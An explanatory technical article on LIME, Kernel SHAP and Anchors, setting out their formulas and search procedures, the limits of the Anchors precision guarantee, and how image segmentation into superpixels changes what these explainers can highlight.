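# Limits of Anchors and other perturbation-based explainers: dependence on image segmentation and the lack of formal guarantees

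## What do LIME, SHAP and Anchors tell a user about a prediction?

Perturbation-based explainers explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. They change parts of the input, run the model on each changed version and work out from the outputs which parts mattered. Three of the best known are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, 2016), SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations, 2017) and Anchors (2018). All three can be "model-agnostic", which means they treat the model as a black box, only sending it inputs and reading its outputs. The same program can therefore explain predictions from a decision tree, a neural network or a commercial service whose owner keeps the details secret.

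LIME and SHAP give each part of the input a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to the prediction. Anchors gives a rule that the prediction will almost always stay the same as long as certain parts of the input do. On images, all three usually start by cutting the picture into patches, so the explanation can only consist of those patches.

### Why explain a single prediction

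Much of the case for these methods comes from models that score well for bad reasons. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME revealed a problem that the accuracy figure did not show when it traced one of the classifier's predictions to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class, so the word predicts the class well in this dataset even though it has nothing to do with religion.

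The same paper describes an experiment in which the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten of the students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which patches of each image LIME had highlighted, three still trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow. The flaw was crude and the students knew what kind of thing to look for, but the explanations helped most of those who had missed it to notice it.

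### The steps the methods share

An explainer first needs units that a person can understand, which may differ from those the model computes with. A text classifier may turn words into long lists of numbers, but its explanation will be about words. In a table the units are columns, and in an image they are patches of neighbouring pixels. Single pixels would be a poor choice. Pihlgren and Främling (2024) point out in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* that the information in an image lies mostly in relationships between many pixels, and that changing one pixel hardly changes the prediction.

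The explainer then represents the input as a row of ones, one for each unit, and makes changed copies by turning some of the ones into zeros, which hides those units. Most models cannot accept an input with missing parts, so the explainer needs a rule for how to hide a unit. LIME paints a hidden image patch grey, and the image version of Anchors covers it with another picture. Text versions delete the word or replace it with a different one. The rule for sampling the changed copies, including what fills the gaps, is called the perturbation distribution, or D.

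The model then makes a prediction for every copy, and the explainer condenses these thousands of predictions into a short explanation. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) describes image LIME in essentially the same steps, ten years after LIME was published.

### LIME: a simple model fitted nearby

LIME assumes that even a very complicated model behaves simply enough close to one input for a linear formula to imitate it there. It looks for the formula g that solves

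$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{z,\,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here x is the input, f(z) is the probability that the model gives to the class on a changed copy z, and z′ is that copy's row of ones and zeros. g is a weighted sum of the entries of z′. The squared term measures how far g is from the model's probability on that copy. The factor π makes copies close to the original count for more; it equals exp(−distance²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the influence of distant copies fades. The last term, Ω, penalises complexity, in practice by capping how many units may have a nonzero weight.

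LIME shows the user a weight for each part of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a photograph of an acoustic guitar for which Inception, Google's image network, gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32 and "acoustic guitar" 0.24. The patches with the highest weights for "electric guitar" covered the fretboard, which makes the mistake look fairly reasonable. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten features for any input, so they knew which features it should find, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them.

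"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes two limits of the method. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of present and absent patches can express the reason, because the sepia is in all of them. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear formula will approximate it well.

### Kernel SHAP: the same regression with different weights

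SHAP scores are based on Shapley values, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. A unit's score is the change in the model's output when that unit is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the units. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proves that, among explanations that are sums of per-unit scores, only this one has three properties. First, the scores and a baseline add up exactly to the model's output. Second, a unit missing from the input scores zero. Third, if the model changes so that a unit contributes at least as much as before, whatever other units are present, its score does not fall.

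Averaging over every order is hopeless for more than a handful of units. Kernel SHAP, the model-agnostic version, gets the scores from LIME's regression instead. It drops the penalty Ω and replaces LIME's distance-based weights with

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where M is the number of units and |z′| is how many of them the copy keeps. With four units, a copy that keeps one or three of them gets a weight of 1/4, and a copy that keeps two gets 1/8. The nearly empty and nearly complete copies count most, because they isolate what a single unit does. For the completely empty and completely full copies the weight is infinite, which in practice means that the formula has to match the model exactly on those two.

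The regression's solution equals the Shapley values if it runs over all possible copies, and approximates them if it runs over a sample. Either way, the scores depend on what the model receives in place of the hidden units. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that, by default, kernel SHAP fills them from fixed reference data and so assumes that the features are independent.

### Anchors: an if-then rule

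In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), who developed LIME, also object that users cannot tell which other inputs a LIME weight applies to. Their example is a neural network that judges whether a film review is positive. For "This movie is not bad", the network predicts "positive", and LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight, which is accurate for this sentence. But a user would be wrong to apply that weight to "This movie is not very good", where "not" does nothing to make the prediction positive. Li and Lee (2023) reproduce the example in their lecture slides, *Explanations for ML Models*.

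The anchor for the first sentence is the pair {not, bad}: if both words are present, the network predicts "positive". It plainly does not apply to the second sentence, which lacks the word "bad", and so the user has no temptation to stretch it. In symbols, a set of features A that the input x satisfies is an anchor if

$$\Pr_{z\sim D(\cdot\mid A)}\bigl[f(z)=f(x)\bigr]\;\ge\;\tau$$

The left side is the anchor's precision, which is how often the model repeats its original prediction when the features in A are fixed and the rest are drawn from D. The threshold τ is usually 0.95. Many rules may meet it, so the method searches for the one with the largest coverage (the probability that a rule applies to a random draw from D). Because this search relies on sampling, the chosen rule meets the threshold only with a stated probability.

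To test whether explanations help people understand a model, Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict what various models would do on new inputs, and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. After seeing one LIME explanation of a model that predicts income, the students answered in 89% of cases and were right in 68% of those. After seeing one anchor, they answered in only 43% of cases but were always right. On a model that predicts reoffending, about 98% of their answers were correct with either method. The gain from anchors therefore came largely from students recognizing when they couldn't predict the model. That is useful, but on the income model the students gave more correct answers in total with LIME. The study used tabular data and the wording of questions about pictures, and did not test anchors made of image patches.

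*Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a workshop paper that came before Anchors, gives an example of such an anchor for a picture of a zebra. The anchor is a few striped patches. When those patches stay in place and a random image covers everything else, the network still predicts "zebra" about 95% of the time, even if the animal has no head and fewer than four legs.

### Where the patches come from

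Such a patch is called a segment, or superpixel, and is a connected group of pixels that the explainer keeps or hides as one unit. An algorithm that uses no information about the model draws the borders, usually in one of these ways.

**Quickshift**, introduced in *Quick Shift and Kernel Methods for Mode Seeking* (Vedaldi and Soatto, 2008), describes each pixel by its position and colour and estimates how many similar pixels lie close by. It links each pixel to the nearest one in a denser spot, cuts the links that are too long, and treats each group of pixels still linked as a segment. The user cannot set the number of segments in advance. *How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation* (Garreau, 2022) shows a photograph in which the default settings split one nearly uniform area into 56 segments.

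*SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods* (Achanta, Shaji and colleagues, 2011) describes SLIC, which starts from a chosen number of centres spaced evenly over the image. SLIC assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, using a distance that combines colour and position, then moves each centre to the average of its pixels. About ten rounds are enough. The user controls the approximate number of segments and how compact they are.

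A grid cuts the picture into equal rectangles regardless of its content. Pihlgren and Främling use a seven-by-seven grid of 49 segments.

The original image version of Anchors uses Quickshift to divide an image into segments, and according to Garreau, LIME also uses Quickshift by default for images. The later Alibi library lets users of Anchors choose Quickshift, SLIC, a third built-in algorithm or their own function, as documented in Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_image module*. Two people who report "the anchor" for the same prediction may therefore have been choosing from quite different sets of segments.

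### "This part contributed" and "this part is enough"

An attribution and an anchor can differ without either being wrong, because they describe different properties of a prediction. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) shows this with classifiers simple enough to check by hand. One of them calls a review positive if it contains both "not" and "bad", or if it contains "good". For a review with all three words, LIME gives "not" and "bad" equal positive weights and "good" a higher one. The Shapley values for "not", "bad" and "good" are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 respectively. Anchors returns only {good}, since "good" is enough by itself and makes a shorter rule than {not, bad}.

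Lopardo and Garreau also measured how well each method finds the words with the largest weights in a simple statistical classifier, and LIME did better than Anchors. On a set of film reviews, the overlap between the anchor and the words with the largest weights averaged only 0.22 out of 1. The comparison is slightly unfair to Anchors, since an anchor was never meant to rank words, but anyone who reads the highlighted words as "the most important ones" will be misled.

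An attribution summarises the model's behaviour over many changed copies of the input. It can be a bad summary, but no single input contradicts the statement that "good" contributed 2/3. In contrast, "these features are enough", taken literally, means that every input with these features gets the same prediction. A single counterexample, which is an input that has the features but gets a different prediction, refutes it.

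Lopardo and Garreau apply Anchors to a classifier that calls a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". When the review praises the food with four "very"s before "good", the anchor contains both words, but with five "very"s the anchor is only {good}. This happens because their version of Anchors blanks out each word outside the rule with probability one half. With five "very"s, at least one survives in 1 − 1/32, or about 97%, of the perturbed copies of the review, which is enough for {good} to pass the 95% threshold. With four, the share is 1 − 1/16, just under 94%, which is too low. The classifier calls "Food is good!" negative even though it satisfies the rule {good}.

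{good} is still a valid anchor, because the definition tolerates exceptions in up to 5% of draws from D. It is not literally sufficient for the prediction, but readers can easily take the word "sufficient" literally. Ribeiro and colleagues put it in quotation marks in the abstract of the Anchors paper but not in the conclusion.

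## What exactly does Anchors guarantee?

{good} passed as an anchor although the classifier labels "Food is good!" negative, so the guarantee behind an anchor must be weaker than the word "sufficient" suggests. The guarantee is that, with a stated probability, the rule keeps the prediction unchanged on at least a stated share of inputs drawn from D. Each part of that guarantee allows exceptions, and the search that finds the rule introduces further compromises.

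### Precision, coverage and the condition on them

Ribeiro and colleagues write the precision of a rule A as an expected value:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(z\mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\bigr]$$

The term in brackets equals 1 when the model gives the changed copy z the same prediction as x, and 0 otherwise.

Nobody can compute this number exactly for an arbitrary model, because that would mean running the model on everything D can produce. The search has to estimate it from a sample, and the formal requirement allows for this:

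$$P\bigl(\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge\tau\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

The outer probability is over the random samples used to estimate a rule's precision. The true precision is fixed but unknown, and an unlucky sample can make a poor rule look good. With τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, at most about one run in twenty should end with a rule whose true precision is below 0.95.

The two allowances are easy to confuse. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, for instance, writes the condition as agreement with probability at least 1 − δ, which uses δ in place of 1 − τ and omits the separate allowance for sampling error.

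Among the rules that meet this requirement, Anchors looks for the one with the largest coverage, which it measures on draws with nothing fixed in advance:

$$\mathrm{cov}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\bigl[A(z)\bigr]$$

where A(z) is 1 if z meets every condition in A and 0 otherwise. The complete task is then

$$\max_{A\;:\;P(\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge\tau)\ge 1-\delta}\mathrm{cov}(A)$$

Raising a rule's precision usually lowers its coverage. The empty rule applies to every input, so its coverage is 1, but its precision is usually too low. A rule that fixes every feature of x has perfect precision but applies to almost no input other than x.

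The meaning of coverage depends on the type of data. For tables, D consists of real records with some columns swapped, so a coverage of 10% means that the rule fits roughly one record in ten. For images, the Alibi library hides each segment with probability one half in a random draw, as documented in Seldon's *anchor image*. A rule made of k segments then has a coverage of (1/2)^k, which is 50% for one segment and 12.5% for three. This figure depends only on the length of the rule, so users cannot learn from it how many other photographs the explanation fits. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit when they write that their image perturbations cannot be used to compare explanations across images.

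### How the search finds a rule

An image cut into 49 segments allows about 563 trillion rules, which is too many to try, so Anchors builds rules one condition at a time. It starts from the empty rule, makes one candidate for each condition it could add, picks the most precise candidate, and extends that one in the same way.

Each round needs precision estimates for all the candidate rules, and every draw requires a run of the model. To use these runs efficiently, Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates and wants to find the best one in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine. One pull means drawing a copy of the input from D with the candidate's conditions fixed, running the model on it, and recording a 1 if the prediction stayed the same and a 0 if it changed.

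The algorithm for choosing the pulls is KL-LUCB, which keeps a confidence interval around each candidate's precision. If a share p̂ of n draws has agreed with the original prediction, the interval contains every value q for which

$$n\left[\hat p\,\ln\frac{\hat p}{q}+(1-\hat p)\,\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-q}\right]\le\beta$$

The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the "KL" in the name), which measures how badly a true precision of q would fit the observed share. The limit β rises slowly with the number of candidates and the number of steps, and it is higher when δ is smaller. With ten candidates, δ = 0.05 and the constants in Seldon's Alibi code, a candidate with agreement on 90 of 100 draws gets an interval from about 0.68 to 0.99. With agreement on 900 of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 0.84 to 0.95.

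At each step KL-LUCB draws new samples for just two candidates: the one with the highest observed precision, and the rival whose interval reaches highest. Candidates that are clearly worse use up no more runs. The contest ends once the rival's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε. If A* is the candidate with the highest true precision, the winner A satisfies

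$$P\bigl(\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge\mathrm{prec}(A^*)-\varepsilon\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

The winner of a round may be only the best of several poor candidates, so the search next compares the winner's interval with τ. If τ lies inside the interval, the search keeps sampling until it no longer does. The rule is an anchor if the lower bound rises above τ, and it needs another condition if the upper bound falls below τ.

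This simple version cannot undo a bad choice, and it stops at the first anchor it finds. The full method is a beam search, which keeps the B best candidates from each round instead of only one. It also continues after finding an anchor, in case another has larger coverage. Adding a condition cannot increase a rule's coverage, so the search can discard any candidate that covers no more than the best anchor so far. When no candidates remain, it returns the anchor with the largest coverage.

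The paper's settings differ from the defaults of Alibi's image explainer, which are looser in three of four cases:

| Setting | What it controls | Anchors paper | Alibi, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ | required precision | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| δ | permitted chance of a wrong estimate | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| ε | tolerance when choosing between candidates | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| B | candidates kept after each round | 10 | 1 |

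ε here is a tolerance in the search. It has nothing to do with the ε that measures how far a pixel may change in work on robustness. Alibi adds to the confusion by calling the search tolerance "tau" and the required precision "threshold". Ribeiro and colleagues left an analysis of how sensitive the results are to B, ε and δ for later work.

### Where exceptions can come from

The most visible allowance is τ, which let {good} pass despite its exceptions. Precision is an average, so it does not depend on how the failures are spread. If 4% of the draws for a loan model represent applicants from one region, an anchor could fail for every one of them and still have a precision of 96%, and a user from that region would get a rule that is wrong about people like them.

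δ covers a different kind of failure, in which the sample was misleading and the rule does not really have a precision of 0.95. The formal requirement puts no limit on how far below 0.95 the true figure may then be. Nor does δ cover the search as a whole. The statement about picking a nearly best candidate applies to one round, so over three rounds with δ = 0.05, the chance of at least one bad pick could be as high as 15%. A bad pick need not produce an invalid anchor, since the comparison with τ still follows, but it can lead to a longer or narrower rule than necessary.

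The dependence on D seems to me the most consequential of the allowances, because it is the hardest to notice.

The 0.95 is a share of the samples drawn from D, so the same rule can have a different precision under a different D. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) show that an anchor's precision equals what they call sufficiency, the probability that another input to which the explanation applies gets the same prediction. They define sufficiency relative to the population in which people use the model. They remark that an explanation of an animal recogniser may reasonably ignore marsupials in North America, but not in Australia.

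They also estimated how well anchors for a sentiment classifier held on real film reviews, and the average was 0.61. That is far below 0.95, but the true figure is probably higher by an unknown amount, because their estimator gives zero to any explanation that fits no other review in the sample. It even gave zero to a method that highlights the entire text, whose true score is 1.

Alibi's image explainer shows how much an anchor's precision can depend on D. Suppose a picture has ten segments and the anchor consists of two. Each of the other eight disappears with probability one half, so a typical draw still shows about four of them, and only one draw in 256 removes all eight. The model could change its prediction every time the anchor appears alone, and the anchor's precision could still be 99.6%. The Anchors paper instead describes covering all the segments outside the anchor with another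 image, which is a considerably harder test.

A similar mismatch occurs with text. The Anchors paper describes replacing words with similar ones of the same part of speech, but Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) found in *A Sea of Words* that the official code blanks words out at random, as in the example with five "very"s. The guarantee from the code therefore covers different sentences from the ones the Anchors paper describes.

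### What the guarantee leaves out

Anchors does not guarantee the shortest possible rule. Its definition does not require every condition in an anchor to be necessary, and the search never removes a condition, even if a later addition makes it redundant. Lopardo and colleagues proved that an exhaustive version of Anchors, which compares all rules using their exact precision, never includes a word that the model ignores. But when they ran the official code 100 times on a classifier that gave the word "indie" a weight of zero, "indie" appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors. They suspect that the approximate search is the cause.

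**Anchors does not guarantee the largest coverage.** The optimisation problem is to maximise coverage, but beam search may miss the best rule. Two conditions can be much more useful together than separately, and if neither is among the B candidates kept in the first round, the search never tries the pair. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the official text code minimises the number of words instead of maximising coverage, since short rules tend to apply more widely and coverage can take a lot of computation. In practice the search does this fairly well. On simple if-then classifiers and decision trees, its anchors were identical to those of a nearly exhaustive search, and on three other kinds of model the average overlap ranged from 0.68 to 0.93 out of 1.

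Anchors does not guarantee a unique answer. When a model is very confident, many different rules can pass, and the official code in effect picks among them at random. Lopardo and colleagues compared anchors for a logistic classifier of Yelp reviews with the words that had the largest weighted influence on it. The overlap averaged 0.35 over all positive reviews, but 0.80 over those where the classifier's confidence was below 0.75. An anchor for an easy prediction may therefore be one of many equally good ones, and a user who sees only that anchor cannot tell whether it is.

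An anchor doesn't cover inputs where its rule does not hold, so it is not evidence that its features are necessary. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) gives the example of a film review that a model classified as positive, with the single word "bittersweet" as the anchor. An edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed a few other words, and the model classified it as negative. The anchor could not help anyone predict this change because it no longer applied.

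The guarantee doesn't cover inputs that D never produces. If D fills the gaps only with a segment's average colour, the precision doesn't measure how the model behaves when they are filled with grass or sky. Replacing an anchor's background can therefore change the prediction without violating the guarantee, and a solver that checks every allowed input can find counterexamples to a valid anchor.

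Two anchors with opposite predictions can apply to the same input. This could not happen if anchors were strictly sufficient rules, because each would fix the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues consider such conflicts unlikely and suggest that users who find one investigate further and perhaps raise τ.

They also describe a case in which the guarantee holds but is of little use. A model gave a person a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000, so almost any change to the record would alter the prediction. The anchor contained nine of the record's twelve features, and the user could learn little from it except that the case was near the decision boundary.

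### How software loosens it further

In rare cases KL-LUCB needs an enormous number of samples to separate two candidates of nearly equal precision. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a larger ε, a larger δ, or a maximum number of samples. If the maximum ends the sampling while the intervals still overlap too much, the program has to choose between the candidates from their observed averages, and the stated probabilities no longer apply.

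Anchors is slow, which gives users a practical reason to accept a weaker guarantee. In tests reported in *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), it took an average of 61 seconds to explain one prediction of an image classifier, and 513 seconds for one text classified by the language model Llama 3 8B. Yu and colleagues set δ to 0.6 in their experiments and called this the default of Anchors, although the original paper used 0.05. Under the formal definition, δ = 0.6 would allow the estimate to be wrong more often than not.

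Alibi also accepts rules under a looser condition than the paper does. Seldon's *anchor base* lists a margin of 0.05 around the required precision. In the code, a rule passes if its observed precision is at least 0.95 and its lower bound is above 0.90, whereas the paper requires the lower bound to exceed 0.95. A rule with a true precision of 0.91 can therefore pass even when the confidence interval is correct. With δ = 0.1 and one candidate kept per round, 96 agreements in 100 draws are enough for Alibi, while getting the lower bound above 0.95 at the same rate of agreement would take about 2,000 draws.

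Sometimes no rule passes. In principle one always should, because a rule that fixes the whole input has a precision of 1. But Alibi sorts numerical columns into bins, so fixing someone's age to "28 to 37" still lets the exact age vary, and users can also limit the length of a rule. When Alibi finds no anchor, it returns the most precise candidate it has and logs a warning, so someone who sees only the highlighted features will take them for an anchor.

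### The evidence that anchors help

Despite these gaps, anchors did well in the original experiments. Ribeiro and colleagues first simulated users on three tabular datasets, about income, reoffending and loans. They trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network on each. A simulated user saw the explanation of one prediction and used it to predict the model's output on new records. With anchors, the user was right in 93.4% to 99.7% of the cases the rule covered, depending on the dataset and model. A user who applied LIME's weights to every record, even those very different from the one explained, was right in 65.7% to 81.0%.

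Only two of the nine averages for anchors were below 95%, both on reoffending. This is good evidence that the method works when D resembles the data on which people apply the rules, as it did here because D drew on records from the same datasets. However, the naive LIME user is a weak baseline. Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated a user who relied on LIME only when its formula gave a high enough probability, with a threshold chosen to match the precision of anchors. This user could make predictions for more records than the anchor user in five of the nine comparisons and for fewer in the other four. Real users could not choose the threshold as well, because the researchers used the test data to find it.

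A single anchor usually covers a small share of the records, between 1.1% and 28.6% in these simulations. Showing several well-chosen anchors increases coverage. For the boosted trees on the reoffending data, a random anchor covered 4.8% of the records on average, while ten anchors chosen for their joint coverage together covered about 50%.

In the study with 26 students, each round had ten new records or 20 new questions about a picture. The table adds the pictures, the rounds without explanations and the rounds with two explanations to the results already given. Each cell gives precision (the percentage of the students' answers that were right), coverage (the percentage of cases they answered) and the average time per prediction in seconds.

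| Explanations seen | Income | Reoffending | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 / 79.6 / 29.8 | 83.1 / 63.5 / 35.7 | 61.5 / 39.8 / 18.7 | 68.4 / 30.8 / 13.9 |
| One from LIME | 68.3 / 89.2 / 28.5 | 98.1 / 55.4 / 24.6 | 57.5 / 71.5 / 8.6 | 76.3 / 54.2 / 11.1 |
| One anchor | 100.0 / 43.1 / 13.0 | 97.8 / 24.6 / 14.4 | 93.0 / 31.9 / 5.4 | 98.9 / 27.3 / 3.7 |
| Two from LIME | 89.9 / 78.5 / 37.8 | 72.9 / 63.1 / 24.4 | – | – |
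| Two anchors | 87.4 / 62.3 / 10.5 | 95.8 / 45.4 / 19.2 | – | – |

Students worked faster with anchors in every comparison, and 21 of the 26 preferred them. Their precision also varied much less with anchors. On the first picture, one LIME explanation made students answer far more often and slightly less accurately than with no explanation. But LIME's lead in total correct answers, already seen on the income model, holds in all six comparisons. Anchors are the better choice if a wrong prediction is much worse than an "I don't know".

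Hase and Bansal objected to that design. Students could score well by guessing the true label, since the models were often right, and letting students decline to answer favoured explanations that apply to very few cases. In their own test, 32 undergraduates had to answer every time, and the model was right on exactly half of the examples. They measured how much the students' accuracy rose after seeing explanations. Anchors raised it by 5.0 percentage points on tabular data (margin of error 8.6) and by 1.7 on text (margin of error 9.4), but neither gain was statistically significant. LIME raised it by 11.3 points on tabular data, which was significant, and by 1.0 on text, which was not.

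Participants in the later study could not decline to answer, so it measured a different skill from the first. Its results also have wide margins of error, so a modest benefit is still possible. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation (2022)*, which used a trained model in place of human participants, gives some support to the later study's ranking. After training on 1,000 examples, the trained model predicted the explained model's output with 100% accuracy from LIME explanations and 93.7% from anchors.

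None of these experiments tested image anchors. For those, the original paper gives an example, not a measurement. It pastes a few patches of a beagle into other scenes, and Google's Inception network still predicts "beagle" with more than 90% confidence. The composites include a beagle underwater and one with a human body. Ribeiro and colleagues call this choice of D "quite unrealistic", but argue that it shows how little of the dog is enough for the prediction.

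## Why does an image explanation depend on how the image is cut up?

Quickshift divided the beagle picture into patches before Anchors ran the network on any changed copies. Any anchor for that picture had to be made up of whole patches, so if a border between patches runs through the dog's ear, no anchor can consist of the ear alone.

### From pixels to switches

When an image is cut into d segments, the explainer can only keep or hide each segment as a whole. An anchor is a set of segments that must be kept, so there are 2^d possible anchors. An example in Seldon's documentation of Anchors sets SLIC to cut a photograph of a cat into 15 segments, which allows 32,768 anchors. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 2^50,176 possible sets of pixels, but with 15 segments the anchor can only be one of 32,768 of them.

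LIME's weights can take any value, so its explanations are not limited to the 2^d sets that can be made from d segments. But LIME fits the weights to the model's outputs on at most 2^d different images, and every pixel in a segment gets the same weight. The usual display highlights only the segments with the highest weights, so it shows one of those 2^d sets.

Suppose two people cut the same photograph into different segments. Their explanations can highlight the same region only if its outline follows segment borders in both versions. If no borders coincide, the explanations must differ unless both highlight the whole image or nothing, even though the model and the photograph are the same. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes the segments as defining the question that the explanation answers.

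### A small cue in a large segment

A small example shows how segmentation affects an explanation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels is cut into 25 segments of 400 pixels each. The model outputs 1 if all 40 pixels of a small bright mark are visible, and 0 otherwise. The explainer hides each segment with probability one half by filling it with black.

In the first version the whole mark lies inside one segment, S. The empty rule has a precision of 50%, because S is visible in half of the copies. Fixing any other segment leaves the precision at 50%, while fixing S raises it to 100%. Anchors therefore returns {S}, which highlights 400 pixels, although only 40 of them affect the model's output. LIME gives S a weight of 1 and every other segment a weight of 0, which *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) proves for detectors of this kind. Both methods pick the right segment,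 but neither shows which tenth of it matters. The output would be the same if the mark sat in another corner of S or filled it completely.

Merging can also hide a cue altogether. For a model that simply adds up weighted pixel values, Garreau and Mardaoui show that the LIME weight of segment j is

$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u\,(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u)$$

where J_j is the set of pixels in the segment, λ_u is the model's coefficient for pixel u, ξ_u is the pixel's value, and the barred ξ_u is the value that replaces it. If the cue adds 0.5 to the output and the pixels around it subtract 0.4, the segment's weight is 0.1. A segment elsewhere with a weight of 0.2 would rank above it.

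### The same cue across a border

If one border moves so that 20 pixels of the mark fall in segment S1 and 20 in S2, with both segments still 400 pixels, the empty rule now has a precision of 25%, and S1 or S2 alone reaches 50%. Only the pair reaches 100%, so the anchor is {S1, S2}. It highlights 800 pixels, twice as many as before, although the model and the picture have not changed.

LIME's answer follows from a formula that holds when all copies count about equally in the regression:

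$$\beta_j=2\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[f]\bigr)$$

Here z_j = 1 means that segment j is visible. If the mark spreads over p segments, all of them are visible in 1/2^p of the copies. Among copies that show a particular one of these segments, the share is 1/2^(p−1). The difference is 1/2^p, and doubling it gives each segment a weight of 1/2^(p−1). Two segments get 1/2 each, three get 1/4 and four get 1/8. Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME on a handwritten digit, filling the hidden segments with black, and got weights close to these values.

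They describe the importance as evenly divided between the pieces, but the total also shrinks once there are three or more. Three pieces have a combined weight of 3/4, and four have only 1/2. Shapley values have to add up to the model's output, so they would give each of four pieces 1/4. LIME can therefore rank a cue lower simply because several borders cross it.

Neither explanation depends on how much of the mark each segment contains. If 38 of the mark's pixels lie in S1 and two in S2, LIME still gives each segment a weight of 1/2, and the anchor still contains both. The user then sees S2 highlighted because of two pixels in 400.

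The split raises another problem if the detector can recognise the mark from either half:

| Where the mark lies | What the detector needs | Anchor | Pixels highlighted | Mark pixels among them | LIME weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | the whole mark | {S} | 400 | 40 | S: 1 |
| S1 and S2 | the whole mark | {S1, S2} | 800 | 40 | S1: 1/2, S2: 1/2 |
| S1 and S2 | either half | {S1} or {S2} | 400 | 20 | S1: 1/2, S2: 1/2 |

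LIME's weights are the same in the last two rows, although hiding S1 changes the prediction in only one of them. Only the constant term of the regression differs (−1/4 and +1/4), and the highlighted image does not show it. Anchors distinguishes the two cases, but when either half is enough, its choice between S1 and S2 is arbitrary.

A split cue can also make the search harder. In the version the Anchors paper describes, another picture covers everything outside the rule. If the detector needs the whole mark, every single-segment rule then has a precision of zero, so the search cannot rank them in the first round. If the search keeps ten of the 25 candidates at random, there is a 35% chance that it drops both S1 and S2.

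Many of the scanned pages in RVL-CDIP, a standard collection for document classification, carry identification codes that classifiers use as a shortcut to the document's type. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages with LIME. When the segments were the boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around the text, LIME ranked the code as the most important segment on 15 pages. With SLIC segments, the code was in the top five on only five of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39.

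Telnoff and colleagues blame SLIC for merging the code with the background. Merging may not fully explain the result, since a merged cue keeps its full weight in the example above. The rank would fall if the surroundings pushed the prediction the other way, if borders split the code, or if the estimates were noisy. The comparison also favours the text boxes, because the 15 pages are those on which they had succeeded. Still, someone who used only SLIC would probably have missed the shortcut on those ten pages.

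### More segments need more queries

Smaller segments would isolate small cues better, but they would also divide large cues into more pieces and require more computation. In its first round, Anchors compares one candidate per segment. At 100 draws per candidate, that takes 2,500 model runs for 25 segments and 20,000 for 200. KL-LUCB can drop poor candidates early, but it has to sample each of them first.

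For LIME, Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the weights settle close to their limit once the number of copies is of the order of

$$d^{7}\,e^{4/\nu^{2}}$$

times factors for the desired accuracy and confidence, where ν sets how quickly distant copies lose influence. Doubling the number of segments multiplies this by 128. It is a number that is certain to be enough, not a forecast of what LIME needs. With the default ν of 0.25, the exponential factor alone exceeds 10^27, while LIME normally uses 1,000 copies.

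A more practical problem is that random copies become more alike as the number of segments, d, grows. With 50 segments, nearly all copies show between 30% and 70% of them. With 200, nearly all show between 40% and 60%, so the regression contains almost no copies that resemble the original. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues demonstrated this effect in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024). They took a photograph that a network classified as a hyena with 99.46% probability and cut it into 50, 100, 150 and 200 segments, using 1,000 copies each time. With more segments, the model's outputs varied less across copies, and LIME's weights became smaller and more uniform, until no part of the picture stood out.

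The fill colour, as well as sampling, may flatten the outputs. Rashid and colleagues filled each hidden segment with its average colour. Small segments tend to be nearly uniform in colour already, as Sokol and Flach point out, so hiding them this way changes the picture less.

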